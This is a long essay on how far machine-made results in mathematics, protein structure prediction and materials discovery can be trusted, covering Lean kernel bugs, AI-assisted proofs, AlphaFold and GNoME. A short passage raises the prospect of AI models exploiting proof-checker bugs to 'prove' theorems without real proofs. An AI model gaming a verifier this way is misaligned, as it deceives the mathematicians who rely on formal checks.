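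*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what had happened. In Lean, every object has a type, and the kernel has to check that each object is used only where its type allows. The bug affected types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles these by building a simpler, temporary type. A parameter that did not appear in the data the original type stores was missing from the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put nonsense in that position and derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including the falsity of the Collatz conjecture.

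Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because another part of Lean catches the invalid definition first, so the author had to send it straight to the kernel. De Moura does not think this excuses the bug, since a kernel is supposed to reject bad input wherever it comes from. His team pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a small example.

The old version of nanoda had failed for a different reason. It checked the neglected parameter, but an unrelated bug let this nonsense through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean's kernel. But lean4lean shared the kernel's bug, because its author had adapted that part from the official code. This is a *correlated error*, a mistake that several checks miss for the same reason.

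Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by the extra checkers. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than a published proof, so they don't contradict Paulson's claim about past cases, but they do show that a second checker can catch such errors.

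AI makes the problem more pressing because models have become good at finding bugs in kernels, and a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

### What a verified checker adds

Joachim Breitner's own answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, meaning that all the accepted definitions and theorems can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory is itself inconsistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. It also answers the separate worry that Lean's rules of logic might be faulty even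 if implemented perfectly.

Relying on con-leche still requires some trust. It is written in Lean, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler and the other software it runs on could contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound.

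Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks. A suspicious reader may not like seeing one company's models on both sides, but nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the export and repeat the work. Few published theorems have evidence this good, since an error caused by a kernel bug would have to get past at least four checkers, one of which has a proof that this cannot happen.

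### OpenAI's 722 papers

"Checked in Lean" can mean much less, as the release that prompted Buzzard's questions shows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers from an internal model. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, each of which can contain several papers on related results, so the papers do not represent 722 solved problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups with 73 papers in theoretical computer science, and 37 groups with 50 papers in combinatorics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) treats the groups as 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine counts 377 results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers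 as researchers challenge its closed model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Roughly one in eleven therefore led to something the company published.

Buzzard says that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, fewer than the number of papers with code, probably because one theorem can belong to more than one paper. In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main theorem. It released code to go with the papers, and some of that code covered intermediate results.

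Even when the formal statement is right, the code may not support the written argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying an argument that no machine has checked. This problem did not arise with Alpöge's release because it had no written argument.

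OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day. One contained a sign error that ruined a construction the other two relied on, which shows how quickly a mistake spreads when AI-written papers build on each other. None of the three had a Lean proof, and OpenAI had warned that some results without one could have problems.

By mid-November nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on many of the papers with Lean code. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. But the Riemann proof attracted dozens of volunteers within a day because the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few people will volunteer to test a lemma about matroids. A scientist who wants to rely on a less famous result should first find out whether anyone has run the tests on it.

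Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a more basic reservation. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes claims that have passed a Lean check, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He does not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. Most of what mathematicians cite would also fail this strict standard for knowledge, and a result can deserve acceptance without meeting it.

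### How far people understand the proof

Alpöge had predicted that a much shorter proof would follow quickly. In the first few days volunteers cut the code by about a fifth. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition with guidance for humans has about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer can build the new version in one or two hours.

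By Jay's rough conversion, 76,000 lines correspond to a little under 1,300 pages of written mathematics. A specialist could conceivably read that much, but nobody has yet turned the code into such a paper. Progress slowed after the rewrite. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, notes in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) that contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes in two days but barely shortened the readable edition. He still does not find the proof elegant.

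People do understand the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* and subtract its expected value. Show that, over long ranges of arbitrarily large *x*, combinations of such sums never rise much above √*x*.
2. Suppose that the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line. The ripple from that zero would push the combined sum above this bound somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
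3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right. So there are none on the left either, and all the zeros that the hypothesis concerns lie on the line.

The second and third stages use familiar methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory and chains together about √*x* constructions known as theta lifts. Human accounts also explain this stage least fully. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the main bound but reduces the bound to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those proofs.

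Many mathematicians want to understand the proof. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. De Toffoli and Duede's demand for intelligible proofs remains unmet, but this does not cast doubt on the theorem's truth.

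A related AI proof became understandable much sooner. One of OpenAI's October results was the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker claim that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance to the left of the line with real part 1, though they might still lie off the line at 1/2. Number theorists had worked through the argument within two weeks, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes. The proof connected existing concepts in unexpected ways and introduced no new ones. Some of its techniques came from Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among the people studying it.

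An argument found by an AI can still be clear to experts. The quasi-Riemann proof was easier to understand than the full proof because it combined ideas that a few specialists already knew well. The full proof combines far more ideas, and hardly anyone is an expert in all the areas involved.

Radziwiłł also told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. A mathematician uneasy about relying on the November proof can often start from the October one instead. It gives a weaker bound on the errors, but people have read its argument.

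### A human proof with no machine check

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without any AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Brian Conrad, a colleague whose judgement he greatly trusted, had been examining the draft for months and that it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to show it to more people before announcing it. Vakil released it early and asked readers to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

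About eight hours later, he added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of various AI models, as Torres recounts. Masullo may yet fix the problems. But on that day, the human-readable proof, which a respected expert had spent months reading, was in much more doubt than the one almost nobody could follow.

Drawing broad conclusions about human mathematics from one unfinished draft would be unfair, especially as its supporters had not meant to publish it yet. The main difference was that Masullo's argument had no formal version. If he had tried to write one, any step he could not justify would have stopped the code from compiling or appeared as a placeholder in the list of axioms.

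## AlphaFold's predicted protein structures

A program can check a proof line by line even if nobody understands it, but a machine-made prediction has to be tested against evidence. Biologists can compare a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold with an experiment on that protein, or look at how well the system did on other proteins. They have done both many times since 2020, so they now know fairly well which parts of a prediction they can rely on.

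### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does. A protein's sequence is easy to read, but measuring its shape can take months or years of laboratory work. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of work had covered only 17 per cent of the residues in human proteins.

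In principle, the laws of physics determine how a chain folds, but simulating them takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. The more successful approach used evolution, by comparing the related versions of a protein found in different species. If two residues touch, then when one mutates, the other often does too, so residues that change together across many species are probably close together in the folded chain.

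AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence and related sequences from databases, lined up so that matching residues share a column. The network has one table for these sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues, and it repeatedly updates each table using the other. Some updates work on three residues at a time because their distances have to be consistent, so if A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. A second part of the network begins with all the residues at a single point and moves and turns them into position. The system then feeds its answer back in several times to refine it, and finally outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens.

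People designed this procedure, including the rule about triangles. But the network learned from examples which sequence patterns go with which shapes, and nobody wrote down the rules it learned. Some of the examples were measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. DeepMind also ran an earlier version of the network on about 350,000 other sequences and trained the final version partly on the most confident of those predictions.

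### A confidence score for each residue

AlphaFold gives each residue in a predicted structure a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". The test compares the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with the same distances in the measured structure. Usually no measured structure exists yet, so AlphaFold estimates the test's result. Biologists treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and a score of 70 or more as at least moderate.

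Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 protein chains and found that this line fitted best:

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

A predicted score of 90 therefore corresponds to an actual score of about 88.6 on average, so AlphaFold is barely overconfident. But the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.76, so an individual protein's actual score can be considerably higher or lower than predicted.

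A pLDDT of 90 also does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the residue is in the right place. To turn a score into a probability, someone has to *calibrate* it by collecting many predictions whose answers are known and checking how often those with a given score were good enough. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, do this for AlphaFold's separate scores for the places where proteins touch. They fit a curve that never falls as the score rises, and use it to estimate the probability that the predicted contact meets a chosen standard. This probability is more useful than a raw score to a laboratory deciding whether to spend a year on an experiment.

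AlphaFold's confidence scores vary between organisms. They are very high for 73 per cent of residues in proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, but for only 36 per cent of residues in human proteins.

### CASP and the result of 2020

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did badly in real applications. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the researchers already knew the structures they were supposed to be predicting. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and a group of scientists he led set up a competition to rule this out, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

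CASP takes place every two years. Experimenters who expect to solve a protein's structure soon give the organisers its sequence, and the competing teams submit predictions before the structure becomes public. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with measurements. This is a *held-out test*, meaning a test on cases that developers did not use to build the model. Developers often run such tests themselves, and outsiders have to trust that no answers leaked into the training data. CASP requires much less trust because the teams submit before the answers are public.

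The main score, GDT, measures how many residues are close to their true positions. After laying the prediction over the measured structure, the assessors find the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of where they should be, and take the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60 per cent of residues are within 1 Å, 85 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 85. Roughly, a score of 20 is no better than chance and 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 95, predictions are as accurate as models built from experimental data.

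For about a decade before 2016, the scores barely improved. In 2018, when the first AlphaFold competed, the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while its best rival scored below 60. Its median error for the backbone, the protein's main chain, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best team. CASP's announcement, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), reported that about two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions scored above 90.

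At CASP, DeepMind did not choose the proteins or score the predictions. If it had published the same figures from its own tests, biologists would have had good reason to wait before accepting them. An easy set of proteins could not explain the result either, because other teams worked on the same set and did much worse.

Some of the assessors were still suspicious. At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the team they knew as group 427 had either nearly solved the problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and his colleagues then proposed a test using a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have been leaked. The protein was a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane, and they had been trying to work out its structure for almost a decade. They had X-ray data from crystals of it, but X-ray detectors record only the strength of the scattered waves, not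 their timing, or *phase*, which is also needed to calculate the structure. A sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply approximate phases, a technique called *molecular replacement*.

Researchers readily solved the structure using Group 427's model. Other teams predicted the overall fold correctly, but their models had too many local errors to work well for this. The test was convincing partly because the X-ray data predated the prediction and did not depend on it.

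DeepMind's analysis of CASP 2020 covered only 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that experimenters had added to the Protein Data Bank after the training data cutoff, excluding those with close relatives in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, somewhat larger than at CASP, though whole chains are harder to predict accurately than single domains.

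Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold had solved the basic problem for most single proteins that fold. They dismissed the objection that a solution should bring understanding as semantics, though many philosophers would disagree. But they thought much of the wider problem remained, including how a protein reaches its shape and how that shape changes when the protein binds to something else.

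### Newer versions and the latest rounds

DeepMind later produced AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how several proteins fit together. In May 2024 it introduced AlphaFold 3, which also covers DNA, RNA and other molecules. Predictions of protein complexes at CASP improved greatly in 2022 and much less after that.

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all teams in the 2024 CASP round did well on most single protein domains, and that even for the hardest domains, the best model submitted had the right fold. Teams that used AlphaFold 3 did better than those that relied on AlphaFold 2 alone, especially at estimating confidence and choosing between candidate models. Complexes were much harder, and even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein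 Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

For 2026 the organisers chose problems on which deep learning had disappointed. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) lists antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA, and proteins that take more than one shape. At the results conference in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes the team's method, which runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result. A team can win a category in which every team did badly, so a drug company cannot learn from the rankings how often to believe a predicted antibody structure.

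DeepMind disbanded the AlphaFold team in the summer of 2026, but researchers elsewhere had already taken up the work, as Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. In May, for example, an open-source system called ESMFold2 produced a much larger atlas of predicted structures, which Callaway and Naddaf (2026) describe in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

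### Terwilliger's comparison with experimental data

CASP compares a prediction with a model that experimenters built from their data. Building the model involves some interpretation, so an enthusiast could argue that AlphaFold is right where the two disagree. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) addressed this by comparing both with *electron density maps*, which are calculated from X-ray data and show in three dimensions where the electrons in a crystal are.

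The study used 102 good-quality maps made without any information from the experimenters' models. The process of making the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias left in them should have favoured AlphaFold.

A correlation of 1 between a structure and its map would mean perfect agreement. The predictions averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the experimenters' models. Part of the gap arose because some predicted structures were slightly bent or had two domains at the wrong angle. Correcting these distortions by computer raised the predictions' average to 0.67, still well below that of the experimenters' models.

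Proteins are flexible, though, and two good measurements of the same protein also differ. The team compared 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had formed different kinds of crystal. The typical difference within a pair was 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between a prediction and an experimental model. Flexibility therefore accounts for only some of the disagreement.

The errors depended strongly on AlphaFold's own confidence:

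| Residues compared | Median difference | Share off by more than 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About 10 per cent of the residues that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence were more than 2 Å from their measured positions. Some of these differences may not be prediction errors, since 5 per cent of residues differ by that much between two crystals of the same protein. Most errors were small and a few were very large, so an average would describe them poorly.

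The team also looked at side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the backbone and often do the chemical work. In the parts of predictions with at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent of side chains pointed a different way from those in the experimental model, and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the data. (For two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent.) The papers describing these proteins named 733 residues, mostly because they mattered to how the protein works. AlphaFold got 53 of them clearly wrong, also 7 per cent.

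These figures probably overstate how well AlphaFold performs on human proteins in general. Its confidence scores were very high for 86 per cent of the residues in the sample, more than twice the share in human proteins.

Terwilliger and colleagues call AlphaFold's predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". They recommend experiments to confirm structural details, especially where the protein interacts with something the prediction left out. How much this confirmation matters depends on what the structure is for. Researchers can ignore an error of 1 Å when they compare distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but they often can't ignore it when they fit a drug molecule into a pocket.

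"Hypothesis" seems too cautious a word for the predicted overall fold of a single protein when confidence is high. Given the 2024 results, a biologist can reasonably accept such a fold and use it as a premise in further work, but she should still treat the predicted position of a single side chain as a hypothesis.

### Known limits

AlphaFold 2 does not represent the molecules, metal ions or chemical attachments that a real protein may carry, but it can still predict the shape around them correctly. In one CASP protein, it accurately placed the side chains around a zinc atom without predicting the zinc, presumably because it had been trained on many proteins with zinc bound. It is less reliable when binding changes the protein's shape. One of the hardest CASP targets of 2024 was part of a bacterial defence system, and most teams misplaced the loop that binds its partner.

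Many proteins switch between shapes, but AlphaFold typically predicts only one. Other proteins have *disordered* regions, which have no fixed shape. About 42 per cent of human residues have a confidence score below 70, and many of these are probably in disordered regions. A low score can therefore mean that AlphaFold failed or that there was no single structure to find. For one viral protein in 2024, many teams predicted a helix where the experiment had found a flexible loop, although Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real alternative shape.

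AlphaFold 2 is also insensitive to mutations. Changing one residue can stop a protein from folding properly, but the network may return nearly the same structure as before because the related sequences still indicate the original shape. Researchers therefore cannot rely on comparing AlphaFold's predicted structures with and without a patient's mutation to determine whether it damages the protein.

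### Physics or recall

A program that had learned the physics of folding should work on proteins unlike any in its training data, while one that relied mostly on memorized examples would do well only on proteins similar to those. Current models seem to have learned some of the physics but also to rely partly on memorized examples.

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* gives some of the better evidence that AlphaFold has learned some physics. For each protein in the 2020 CASP competition, the organisers had collected 150 candidate structures from other teams' servers. Without seeing any related sequences, AlphaFold picked out the most accurate candidates better than every method that had entered CASP's contest for this task. So it can recognise a plausible structure without evolutionary data, even though it usually needs that data to find one. Newer versions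 can also predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins from a single sequence.

A protein that does not occur in nature is a harder test. One target in 2024 consisted of residues 776 to 919 of a long protein from a bird virus. The virus cuts that protein at residue 806, so the target contained parts of two natural proteins but neither in full. In the experiment, the cut end folded back and joined a sheet at the other end. Most teams predicted that it would stick out as a long helix, as it apparently does in the complete protein, but four of the Wallner group's five models came close to the right structure. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the networks failed to capture the effect of the cut. This is a single protein, but the wrong predictions seem to reflect recall of training data more than physics.

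Models also perform poorly on small molecules and RNA when they have few similar examples. CASP found that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA in 2024, and that both failed badly without a related structure. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs of proteins and small molecules. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, AlphaFold 3 must have been wrong on more than half of them. The new system shows that there was much more to learn about such cases, though a better score does not by itself show whether a model learned the underlying physics.

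General-purpose AI agents depend even more on examples. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the best coding agents predict structures reasonably well if they can search databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy falls sharply, and they choose between their own attempts hardly better than chance.

A user therefore needs to know how similar a new protein is to those a model has predicted accurately. The range of cases in which a model has been shown to be accurate is its *domain of applicability*, which regulators of chemicals and medicines explicitly ask about. For AlphaFold, this range certainly includes single natural proteins with many known relatives. Its predictions for antibodies, drug molecules and artificial fragments need much more checking.

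### How institutions use the predictions

The Protein Data Bank accepts only structures based on experimental data. DeepMind's predictions of about 200 million structures went into a separate AlphaFold database, which colours each residue by its confidence score. The Protein Data Bank's American website lets users include predictions in a search, but marks them with a different symbol and the label "computed structure model". The AlphaFold database left out viral proteins, which are often harder to predict because they evolve quickly and have fewer known relatives.

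Keeping predicted structures separate from measured ones protects later research. If predictions had entered the archive unmarked, developers would have trained and tested new models on them as though they were measurements. A new model that repeated AlphaFold's mistakes would then have passed its tests. Lean's kernels were affected by the same kind of correlated error. DeepMind did train AlphaFold on some of the model's own predictions, but it knew which structures were predictions and kept only the high-confidence ones.

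Crystallographers rely on predictions more directly, as starting models for molecular replacement. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions worked for some proteins after every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. The two main software packages, CCP4 and PHENIX, can import a prediction and convert its confidence scores into the units crystallographers use for uncertainty about an atom's position. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a PHENIX tool that alternates between predicting the structure and rebuilding it to fit the data.

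Starting a map from an opaque prediction is fairly safe, because the X-ray data can contradict the prediction. In one protein that Terwilliger's team studied, the map had been started from an AlphaFold prediction, yet several of the predicted side chains did not fit the finished map, while the experimenters' versions of them did.

Scientific journals and prize committees have been enthusiastic about AlphaFold without treating its outputs as measurements or certifying any particular structure. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, an editorial in a crystallography journal, call its effect transformative and argue that experiments are still necessary. AlphaFold's inventors won the Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research, in 2023. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, says the award recognised the practical ability to predict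 the structures of the vast majority of proteins from their sequences. The next year the team shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3's code

DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, the paper described the algorithm but included no code, and outsiders could use the system only through a website with a daily limit. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code and never got it.

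Dunbrack and others wrote an open letter to *Nature*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said a paper nobody could reproduce belonged on a company website. By the end of May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. The journal's editor-in-chief seemed to cite biosecurity as a reason for publishing without the code, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind had said its AlphaFold 3 website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

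The company soon promised to release the model within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* adds that only academics could get the trained weights, and that they had to apply for them. The weights are the numbers the network learned, and the code can't make useful predictions without them.

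Outsiders could test AlphaFold 3's accuracy without its code. Teams at CASP in 2024 used it through the website, which allowed each account 20 jobs a day, and the assessors could see that it helped. But through the website alone, outsiders could not look for errors in the program, run it on thousands of cases, or retrain it without certain structures, which would be the most direct test of whether it had memorised them.

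Secrecy had made AlphaFold 3 more opaque than it needed to be, much like the sentencing software COMPAS. Publishing the code ended that secrecy, but nobody can tell from the model's weights why a protein takes a particular shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who develops such systems, wanted an independent reproduction partly so that others could train new versions, and his group began one from the published description. An open reproduction, OpenFold3, was released in October 2025, about a year and a half after the *Nature* paper. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* quotes Stephanie Wankowicz, who helped write the open letter, on how hard it is to evaluate such a product without seeing inside it.

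## New materials proposed by machine learning

Biologists could compare AlphaFold's predictions with protein structures that experimenters had already determined, but nobody can measure the structure of a new material until somebody makes it, which may take months. In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on methods meant to speed this up. In one, DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystals that a neural network had helped it find. In the other, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who examined the results closely doubted that they included many discoveries, and their main objections have held up well.

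### What counts as a discovery

A headline about a new material may be based on any of five claims:

1. A calculation predicts that a particular arrangement of atoms is stable.
2. Someone has made a sample.
3. Measurements show that the sample has the predicted arrangement.
4. Nobody had made it before.
5. It is useful for something.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, ask for predictions that are credible, novel and useful. They call a prediction credible if chemists could make the compound. They would keep the word "material" for compounds that have shown some use.

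Novelty is the hardest of these to define. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can mix within one crystal in any proportion, so a chemist could make a "new" compound every day by changing the ratio slightly. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that anyone who claims a new material should explain how it differs from the known ones.

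### Energy above the convex hull

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other crystals. Take two elements, X and Y, and set the energy of each pure element at zero. Suppose that the only known compound is XY, with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and that someone proposes X₃Y. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of pure X and XY, with half of the atoms in each. The mixture's energy would be

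½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.40) = −0.20 eV per atom.

If X₃Y has an energy of −0.15, it is 0.05 eV per atom *above the hull* and would lower its energy by splitting up. At −0.25 it would beat the mixture. The *convex hull* is the line joining the lowest energies that known crystals and their mixtures can reach at each composition. (With more than two elements it becomes a surface.)

An energy of −0.15 is still lower than that of the pure elements, so X₃Y can have a favourable formation energy without being stable. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* around this difference, because a model can predict formation energies well and still be poor at picking out stable crystals.

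The hull is only a rough guide to what chemists can make. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it doesn't turn into graphite at room temperature. One form of hafnium oxide can store data because a voltage flips its electric polarisation. It lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, according to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026). A crystal on the hull may also be impossible to make if the ingredients react too slowly or form a different compound and stay that way. The hull itself changes, because each new stable crystal can push others off it.

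Researchers usually calculate these energies with *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum equations for electrons. Standard calculations treat the crystal as if it were at absolute zero.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's system GNoME, short for "graph networks for materials exploration". GNoME produced more than a billion candidate materials, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy from which atoms were close to each other. The team ran DFT calculations on the promising candidates, added the results to the training data, and repeated the cycle six times.

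At first, fewer than 6 per cent of the crystals the network picked were stable according to DFT. By the end more than 80 per cent were, compared with about 1 per cent in earlier work. The search found 2.2 million structures below the old hull. Many of these competed with one another, and once the team redrew the hull, 381,000 new crystals remained on it. The previous total was about 48,000.

The high success rate measures how well one calculation agrees with another. The network was trained on DFT results, and DFT was also used to check its predictions, so the check would miss any error that DFT makes consistently. When Merchant and colleagues used a more accurate version of DFT, 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements were still calculated to be stable, as were 87 per cent of the four-element crystals they tested.

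GNoME's search started from databases frozen in 2021, and experimenters kept making crystals after that. They independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures, which shows that the method can find real crystals. These are only 0.2 per cent of the list, but chemists had not tried to make most of the others, and databases of crystal structures don't record failed attempts. We can therefore infer very little from the matches about what share of the list anyone could make.

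According to the paper, it was still an open problem whether chemists could make the crystals and how heat and atoms swapping places would affect them. DeepMind's announcement, by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), was titled *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*.

### What two chemists found in the database

Cheetham and Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, picked 10 entries at random from GNoME's database of 384,870 stable structures. They traced all 10 to structures that chemists already knew, usually with similar elements swapped in. This is a small sample. If a quarter of the entries had entirely new structures, a random 10 would still include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. But they also found problems that affect the whole database.

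Over 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, for example, so actinium is unlikely to be used in batteries. About 23,500 more entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also highly radioactive. Together these entries make up about 11 per cent of the database.

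A more serious problem is *disorder*. A crystal is a repeating pattern of positions. In an ordered compound, each position belongs to one element, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share the same positions more or less at random. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, are so similar that they almost always share positions. GNoME often gave such elements separate positions, which made a known disordered compound look like a new ordered one.

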